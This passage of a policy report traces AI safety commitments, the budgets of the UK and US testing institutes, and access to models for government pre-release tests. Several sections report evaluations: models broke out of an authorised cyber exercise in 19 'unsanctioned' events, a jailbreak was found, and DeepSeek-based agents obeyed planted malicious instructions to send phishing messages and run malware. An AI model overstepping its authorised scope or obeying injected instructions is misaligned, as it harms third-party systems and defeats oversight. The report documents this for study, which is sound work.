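The comparison with AI is imperfect because no comparable data existed for the AI promises of 2023. US law has required many factories to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s, so researchers can compare a chemical company's promises with its emissions. They can also see whether companies outside the programme improved as much, which matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

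Frontier AI developers may find it easier to cooperate than chemical companies do because there are far fewer of them. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups cooperate more easily because one or two members may gain enough to carry most of the burden. But companies in a small group can still be tempted to break their commitments. Anthropic gave its competitors' behaviour as the reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

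Nuclear power shows how an industry's promises can work when a regulator backs them. American operators have their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that it has twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could then inspect and in one case ordered a shutdown. Most of the expertise came from the industry, backed by the threat of government enforcement. This arrangement would suit a government with few AI experts, but it depends on legal powers that Washington did not have over AI companies.

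The chemical industry eventually accepted some outside checks. Answering Lenox's criticism in 2002, it said it had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle. The AI companies promised no outside verification of how they secured their model weights.

### Pledges as groundwork

Several people told Transformer that the White House promises were a good first step, because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of rules in action. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice president, said the promises had been a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world.

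Brandie Nonnecke, who had also criticised the companies' role in setting the terms, defended the commitments on legal grounds in Tech Policy Press. She argued that testing and reporting would produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence. She also thought that a law forcing companies to open their data and models to outsiders might fail in court. She cited a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, which a court struck down for violating the platforms' right to free speech. This is an obstacle to some laws, but a duty to show confidential records to an inspector would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish them, and inspection is enough to check the security of model weights.

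The record since 2023 gives defenders of the commitments some support. Biden turned parts of them into a legal reporting duty within months of the pledge, and the Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight promises. Wang and colleagues note that weight security, where companies scored worst, later appeared in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure. Officials might have reached the same idea without the pledge, since theft is an obvious danger. Still, the norm clearly spread through official documents, though outsiders cannot tell how far it changed the companies' security.

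Officials also seem to have learned to write better promises. In 2024 the White House obtained commitments on the use of AI to create sexual images of people without their consent, and it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. In 2023, by contrast, Scale AI, which mostly prepares training data, had made the same commitment to guard model weights as OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments should state a specific goal and what evidence would show it had been met, and that companies should publish what they have done to keep each promise after, say, six months. The White House could have asked for such reports in July 2023 without employing any model evaluators. Anthropic already keeps a page listing its commitments and what it has done about each one, so the idea is practical. But the page is only Anthropic's own account. Chris Painter of METR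 told Transformer that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

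## How much money and staff did the US and UK institutes get from 2023 to 2025?

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023. By early 2026 the British institute had over a hundred technical staff and a budget of about £60 million a year. The American institute had never received more than $10 million a year, and its first $10 million came from its parent agency's existing budget.

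### The figures year by year

The figures below show money announced, allocated or appropriated, not money spent. An announced sum is one that ministers have promised, an allocated sum is one that a department has set aside in its plans, and an appropriated sum is one that a legislature has given an agency legal permission to spend. The British financial year starts in April of the year shown, and the American one starts in October of the year before.

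| Year | Institute | Budget | Status | Technical staff | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK | £100m for the whole Taskforce, over an unstated period | Announced | 1 in June | Arranged through the Prime Minister's data science team |
| 2023 | US | None | | None known | None known |
| 2024 | UK | Taskforce funding continued, sum not stated | Announced | 23 in February, over 30 in May | Priority on national AI computers promised |
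| 2024 | US | Up to $10m | Appropriated, from NIST's own budget | No known count | $5m of computing from Amazon |
| 2025 | UK | £66m | Allocated | Over 100 | Isambard-AI supercomputer from July |
| 2025 | US | $10m | Appropriated | No known count | No known machine of its own |
| 2026 | UK | £60m | Planned | Over 100 | As in 2025 |
| 2026 | US | $10m | Appropriated | No known count | No known machine of its own |

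The staff figures leave out people who work on policy, operations and strategy. Neither government seems to have published a yearly count that includes them.

### Britain's money

The British institute's initial £100 million covered more than testing models, because the Taskforce also had to promote AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), only the safety work moved to the institute in November 2023, while the other two jobs stayed with the department. It is unclear how the £100 million was divided among the three jobs, so the figure overstates what Britain spent on testing.

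In the same paper, ministers promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it still needed the money, but they did not state the sum. The first clear annual figure is the £66 million DSIT allocated for 2025–26.

The government's June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October, DSIT (2025) spread the money evenly over the four years from April 2026. The resulting £60 million a year is 9 per cent less in cash terms than in 2025–26. DSIT described it as enough to "maintain current operations", so ministers were not planning for the institute to keep growing at its early pace. DSIT also warned that its figures were a guide and might differ from actual spending.

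The break-up of the department in July 2026 raises a further doubt. In the House of Lords, the independent peer Lionel Tarassenko asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum. Computer Weekly reported that he expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI".

### Hiring and pay in London

Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK institute, measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total was over 50 in early September 2023 and 150 by the end of October, but only 168 by January 2024. Headcounts are easier to interpret. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth 2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February, with an average of about seven years' experience each, and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The institute had passed 30 by May. Its annual report for the year to March 2026 gave the total as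 over 100 (DSIT 2026).

The early team included people the companies would have wanted to keep, such as Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. But David Krueger returned to academia after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the Taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, had given up that role by February 2024.

In his second progress report, Hogarth said his hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* quoted him explaining that pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned" and that the leading companies also offered prestige and a chance to learn.

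Civil service pay scales would have made it nearly impossible for the UK institute to hire technical staff, so it added a "technical talent allowance" to the ordinary salary. Its job advertisements offered technical staff packages from roughly £65,000 to £145,000. At the top of that range, the allowance more than doubled an ordinary salary of a little under £70,000. A typical civil servant earned about £34,000 in 2024. Even the top package was well below what a leading American developer would pay a senior researcher, so the institute also had to rely on people who would accept less because they wanted to do the work.

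The UK also used part-time and temporary staffing arrangements. Yarin Gal kept his post at Oxford while serving as a research director, and DSIT was discussing secondments with companies and civil society organisations.

Salaries take up less than half of the UK institute's budget. A hundred technical staff, all on the top package, would have cost £14.5 million before pensions and employer's taxes, less than a quarter of the 2025–26 budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing, outside research and contractors. The small share spent on salaries may also explain how the institute could keep hiring without a rising budget.

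### Access to national computers

DSIT promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded computers for AI research. The largest was to be Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which the government announced in September 2023 and launched in July 2025. It has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, compared with the 3,000 that the Future of Compute panel had asked for.

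The institute therefore spent most of its first two years without the main computer it had been promised, although a small first phase of Isambard-AI ran in 2024. In August 2024 the Labour government also shelved £500 million of planned spending on the AI Research Resource, a public computing programme, then promised in 2025 to expand it twentyfold.

The delay probably did little harm to ordinary testing, which needs few chips, but it would have mattered more for white-box research.

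### Ten million dollars

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in London on 1 November 2023. The Commerce Department put it inside NIST, its standards agency. President Biden's budget for the 2024 fiscal year requested no money for the institute because he had sent the budget to Congress that spring, months before anyone had planned the institute.

Two Democratic senators, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, asked the Senate's budget-writers for $10 million for the US institute in a letter posted on a US Senate website. Congress approved the money in March 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year. The four senators welcomed it as initial funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

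Congress had only given NIST permission to move the money from elsewhere. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides by an agency official, shows that NIST's research funding fell from $890 million to $857 million that year and that "up to" $10 million of the $857 million could go to the institute. If NIST gave the institute the full $10 million, it had $43 million less for other research than the year before. Congress had also told the agency to keep a long list of programmes at their 2023 level, including quantum information, forensic science and graphene, so the institute's money had to come from programmes not on the list.

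Lawmakers had money to add to NIST's account. In the same budget, they raised the funding that NIST only passes on to local projects from $62.5 million to nearly $223 million. That increase would have paid for the institute for 16 years.

For the 2025 fiscal year Biden asked for a large increase. Accounts of its size differ because they count different things:

- $47.7 million more for NIST's work on AI research, standards and testing, including the institute (Szakal)
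- $50 million for the institute, according to Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), from an advocacy group that seems to have rounded the NIST figure and credited it all to the institute
- $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department, in IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, by a think tank

The Federation of American Scientists (2024) published a letter that April urging Congress to provide the full $47.7 million. Congress did not pass a regular budget and instead extended the previous year's funding in March 2025. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the institute and its successor received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

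Amazon donated $5 million of computing, equal to half the institute's annual budget. This created a potential conflict of interest because the institute might have to test Amazon's models.

The US institute's staff numbers are harder to establish than its budget. NIST did not publish a running tally as Hogarth did. In July 2024 the White House reported over 200 AI hires across the government, without giving a figure for the institute. Federal rules capped most salaries at about $192,000 in 2024, so the institute's $10 million budget would have paid for about fifty people at the top rate, with nothing left for pensions, offices or computing. The true number was probably lower, unless other parts of the government lent the institute staff.

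The US institute still made good early hires. Paul Christiano, who co-founded ARC and had advised Britain's Taskforce, became its head of AI safety in April 2024.

### From US AISI to CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House. She left in early February 2025, within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which removed much of the work the Commerce Department had created the institute to do, but the institute stayed open because the department had set it up.

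Later that month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, who are recent hires with little job protection. That could have eliminated nearly all of the institute's staff, since nearly everyone there was a recent hire. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer people, and it is unclear how many of them worked on AI.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre would:

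- serve as the companies' main point of contact in government for testing and joint research
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons
- assess foreign AI systems, including any hidden weaknesses or covert foreign influence
- oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome to American companies

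The second task was close to the old institute's work. The last was new, and it gave a testing body an interest in the commercial success of the companies it tested. In July the administration's AI Action Plan added more work, including evaluations of Chinese models, but the budget stayed at $10 million.

Britain had also dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a Commons committee that "AI Security Institute" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. But the British institute kept its leaders and went on hiring, so the shift in political language towards security does not explain the difference in resources. Trump's election does not explain it either, because Congress had set the American budget at $10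 million while Biden was president.

### Why Britain spent more

Sunak's ministers could create a taskforce, announce £100 million for it and expect Parliament to approve the spending, because their party had a majority. Biden could have the Commerce Department open an institute, but only Congress could fund it, and a 2023 law limited total spending. Britain also gave its institute a plan to 2030, while the American institute had to wait for Congress to fund it each year. Not knowing next year's budget makes it harder to offer experts jobs.

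The British team also had better access to the top of government. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's private office, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. He had the contacts to get things done quickly, although the Taskforce still had to follow the Treasury's ordinary spending rules. Jade Leung later advised the Prime Minister on AI while serving as chief technology officer, according to the AI Safety Institute. The American institute's director worked in an agency within a department, and that agency had frozen hiring.

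NIST gave the US institute a larger share of its research money than DSIT gave the British one. The $10 million was about 1.2 per cent of NIST's research budget, while the £240 million for the British institute is about 0.4 per cent of DSIT's planned research spending over the same four years. The British institute still got far more money because DSIT's budget is much larger.

Pay rules explain less than American officials suggest. Britain's top package of £145,000 was worth about $185,000 in 2024, slightly less than the American cap. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre needed money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He was right, and American officials do face stiffer competition because most of the leading developers are based in their country.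 But the larger difference is that the British institute could afford a hundred such people.

Both parties in Washington supported funding, but the amounts were small. The four senators, two from each party, asked for only $10 million. The House science committee unanimously approved a 2026 bill to write the centre into law, at $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, FedScoop reported. Even if the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

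The comparison understates American testing capacity because the United States spreads its testing across several agencies. By July 2024 the Energy Department was using its own AI testbeds to evaluate models for risks to critical infrastructure and national security, and in his 2025 budget Biden requested $37 million for AI work at the nuclear weapons agency. Britain concentrates its public testing in one institute, though its intelligence and defence agencies may do similar work.

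The claim that weak capacity led governments to rely on promises has to account for how cheap capacity was. Britain ended its shortage of testers for less than a thousandth of its annual public spending, so a continuing shortage in the United States, a richer country, was a political choice. After 2023, lack of capacity could still limit what American officials were able to check, but it was partly a result of how little Congress cared about checking.

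### Against one developer's budget

OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024, according to press reports that autumn. Those figures imply spending of nearly $9 billion, or about $1 million an hour. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent the equivalent of the US institute's budget for the year in about ten hours, and the £66 million that the UK institute received the following year in less than four days.

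Most of OpenAI's money went to training models and running them for customers, which a testing body doesn't need to do. A fairer comparison would be with its spending on safety testing, but OpenAI does not publish that figure. The gap matters most in hiring, because a company spending $9 billion can outbid either government for any researcher.

By November 2026 the American body had become CAISSI and had no permanent director. It was still receiving $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. That fraction matches the £60 million (about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound) that DSIT had planned for 2026–27. Since the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, the British budget was about sixty times larger relative to national income.

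## Did testing by government institutes reduce dependence on developers?

By 2026 Britain's institute could measure for itself how well an unreleased model attacked a computer network. But in September of that year it could not test Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models in existence, because Anthropic did not give it access. Testing had made the British government much less dependent on developers for knowledge about their models, but it still needed their permission to test them almost as much as before.

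A government depends on developers if it has to take their word for what a model can do, or if it needs their agreement to test one. Staff and money can supply the missing knowledge, but they help the government get permission only if developers prefer to share models with skilled testers. That preference is plausible, because a company benefits when an outsider finds a fault before its customers do.

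### Britain's early access

Sunak obtained promises of access before the institute existed, but accounts differ on which companies made them. New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023) named Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Neither ministers nor companies published details such as which models the promises covered or how many days the testers would have, so it was hard to show that a company had broken its promise.

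The disagreement became public in February 2024. China Daily, relaying a Financial Times story, reported that people close to the companies had urged the institute to work faster and had pointed out that its findings did not legally require the companies to change or delay a release. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that his team was "putting that into practice".

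In April Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with the institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the story, Anthropic released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who three years earlier had urged governments to build their own measurement teams, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

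Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His complaint about duplication was reasonable, since a dozen governments might each want two weeks to test the same model. But Meta was turning down an institute that could already test models in favour of one that was still hiring and had not begun testing.

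The AI Safety Institute replied that it had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. This is consistent with Politico's account, because the model could have been Google DeepMind's. Some people at the institute and at one of the developers privately disputed the story, saying DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. Outsiders could not tell who was right because the arrangements were secret.

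In November 2024 officials said that the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey (2024), *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The total may include models that were already public, since the institute had tested some publicly available models that April, so it is a poor guide to how often the institute tested models before release. Officials said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading". They also told Hersey that the government's promised law would make it easier to work with more companies, which suggests that reputation alone had not persuaded every company.

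### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after public release. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Team With US Government on Safe AI Testing*, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

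These voluntary agreements gave the US government access to models, whereas Biden's executive order had required companies to report their own test results but not to hand over a model. The agreements did not depend on the order, so they remained in place after Trump revoked it, though only because both companies still wanted them.

The announcement left the practical terms open. British experience since then gives some idea of how developers and testers have filled the gaps.

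| Question | NIST's announcement, August 2024 | British practice, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long do testers have before release? | No minimum | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Will the developer turn its safeguards off? | No promise | Yes, for some tests of hacking ability |
| Can the institute publish its findings? | No rule | It published results for Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement |
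| Must the company act on them? | No | No |

Developers have sometimes given testers more than they had publicly promised. This suggests good working relationships, but companies can stop providing what they give only by custom.

### What the testers learned to measure

The British and American institutes published their first joint tests in November and December 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. Both teams had access to the models before release and tested them on biology, hacking and software development. They compared the results with those of models already on sale, but cautioned that their time had been limited. The institutes kept cooperating after both were renamed, and NIST lists a later joint exercise.

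By 2026 the British institute's work on hacking had gone much further. The institute uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of data in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. On a cyber range, which is a simulated network, the model has to carry out a long attack in which each step depends on the ones before it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described it as a step up from earlier models. The model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can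 autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had done so before. The institute estimated that such attacks would take human professionals days, as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

The institute's testers had told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it access to the network, which had no security staff or monitoring system. The institute therefore said it could not be certain whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

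A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because a model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time will score three out of ten about as often as six. The Cooling Tower result is more convincing, because no earlier model had finished that range.

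The most useful thing these tests gave the government was a comparison between companies. The institute also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through its set of 95 short hacking tasks, which it sorts into four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported these results for the hardest level and for The Last Ones:

| Model | Expert-level tasks solved | Full attacks on The Last Ones |
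|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | Never finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | Never finished |

(The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 73 per cent that the institute first reported, presumably because it used a different set of expert tasks.)

Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back because it considered the model unusually dangerous. Within weeks, officials in London could see that OpenAI had a model about as good at hacking. A government relying only on Anthropic's account could not have known this, since each company tests its own models in its own way.

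The institute has been less successful at predicting how fast AI's hacking ability will improve. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The institute could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

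### Testing with the filters off

A tester who leaves a developer's safety classifiers on learns little about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them or stolen the weights. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model without the classifiers, because they run on the developer's computers.

In one exercise in 2026, the AI Security Institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on an old range and a new one, with the developers' classifiers switched off. It gave the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and ran them on isolated virtual machines to protect its other systems. This was much more demanding than asking a chatbot questions, because it required compute, a purpose-built range, security staff and the developers' consent.

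The isolation did not fully work. OpenAI reported that the institute had identified 19 events in which models took part in activity outside the authorised exercise. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involved another company's models. The testers had told the models which networks to attack and had named several systems that were out of bounds. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the institute had described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The events gave officials first-hand evidence of models overstepping their instructions. They also showed that realistic government testing of dangerous abilities can cause the accidents it is meant to study.

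The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in the company's own comparison, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get round controls when browsing the web or doing office work. The institute tests models under different conditions on its ranges, where testers have told them to attack. A government with early access can check whether a model's good behaviour in office work carries over to those conditions.

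### Did the findings change anything?

Some findings led companies to repair their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the American testing centre, by then called CAISI, with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that a weakness found by government testers had led it to redesign part of its safeguards instead of patching only that fault. Both accounts come from the companies, which had an incentive to appear responsive, but they describe specific faults and repairs.

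The British government also used the results to protect itself. After the tests of Mythos Preview, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute had already acted on its findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A government minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had used Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release to identify risks. Anyone who runs a poorly defended network benefits from knowing that a model can take it over, even if the developer changes nothing.

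No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a launch because of a British test. Such a case might stay secret, since the company would have little reason to announce it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger protections against hacking and unauthorised actions that the company added before releasing Astra, but it is unclear whether the institute's results prompted any of them.

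The clearest case of officials changing a release came from the United States, where they used legal power. In June 2026 American authorities found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic took its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. Britain had no equivalent power over an American company, so if its testers had found the same flaw, they could only have told Anthropic about it.

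British ministers did not intend the institute to decide on releases. In April 2026 an MP or peer submitted a written question about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive abilities. Narayan answered, in a reply reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the government wanted most AI regulated at the point of use and that the institute's role was to build up evidence for government decisions.

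### Models that no developer can withhold

Institutes depend on developers for permission to test models, except those with open weights. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published tests of three open-weight DeepSeek models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reported that CAISI had compared them with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

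NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. An agent built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in its material. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages and ran malware. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that when testers used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

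CAISI had an interest in the results, since its job included opposing foreign rules that burdened American companies. Its report on DeepSeek described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025), and compared prices and popularity, which matter more to trade than to safety. Sceptics can still rerun the DeepSeek tests because the weights are public, whereas only the British institute and the developer can rerun its tests on an unreleased model.

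Open weights also give a government indefinite white-box access, but its testers can usually start only when everyone else can. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its results, and the copies people had already downloaded could not be recalled, whatever CAISI found. If CAISI was right that DeepSeek lagged behind American developers, the most capable models were not among those a government could test without the developer's permission.

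### When a government cannot get the model

In April 2026, European officials lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about the model, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model directly. The Decoder contrasted this with Britain, whose institute was already running its own tests. Yoshua Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

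Anthropic had a respectable reason to limit access, because the model could help people break into computer systems. In late May it offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides argued for months over the type and extent of access. The American restrictions on foreign users further complicated the talks. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, which ENISA did not get.

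Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and Britain's institute did not get access. The institute said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had the model. IT Pro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before release, but if Politico's 2024 account was right, the same thing had happened with Claude 3.

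This is the closest case on record to a developer refusing one government a model that another received. IT Pro reported that Anthropic had given the model to American organisations similar to the institute. The company said it was coordinating with the US government on wider access. No public source confirms that the Commerce Department's testing centre received it. According to Minval Politika, some Whitehall officials suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model.

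Washington made such a request later that month. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

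Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". But British testers had examined Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which is consistent with that policy if the Americans had finished with Astra first.

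The request meant that by September 2026 Britain's testers needed consent from a company's home government as well as from the company itself, whose consent had been enough in 2024. A company might value the testers' skill or worry about its own reputation, but the government had other concerns. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported British fears that reviewing frontier models would be left to Washington alone.

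Britain had few ways to respond and no legal power to demand a model. It could have waited for a general release and tested the public version with the filters on, but Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale. In July Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had warned that without a plan for its own capabilities the country risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners" (quoted in Grove, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*).

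Persuasion was the only remaining option. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change. He gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The institute's reputation may also have helped, since Washington had more reason to make an exception for a laboratory that produced useful findings.

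A tester who needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over its last one. There is little evidence that Britain's institute held back for this reason. De Zoete's letter was gentle about Anthropic and stressed the "trusted relationships" that let the institute test models representing industry-wide jumps in ability. But the institute did publish its account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour, which was unflattering to Anthropic.

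Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that he did not name all the other models, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

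## Why did Washington choose voluntary arrangements again in 2026?

By the spring of 2026 the US government had much of the technical capacity it had lacked in July 2023. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements for similar testing early in the year, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a critical commentary on Substack, although the announcement later disappeared from the centre's website. The National Security Agency (NSA) was about to take a leading role in testing. President Trump still approved two more voluntary arrangements in under four months, rather than moving towards binding rules, which suggests that a shortage of testers was not what forced Washington to rely on promises in 2023.

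### The signing that Trump called off

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which broke into simulated company networks in British tests in April 2026, changed how the administration thought about AI risk. In *Rapid Response*, a podcast from early May, Rozenshtein and Frazier (2026) spoke with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, about this change, the reported plans to vet models before release, and why the executive branch had no clear legal authority to do so. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines.

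Under the draft order, developers could choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order ruled out any licence requirement.

The White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May. Officials cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March, had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the order, according to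 *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). OpenAI supported it.

Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, who may have exaggerated the influence of one telephone call. But the reported objections were all about regulation, delay and China, not whether government testers were capable of the work.

### Executive Order 14409

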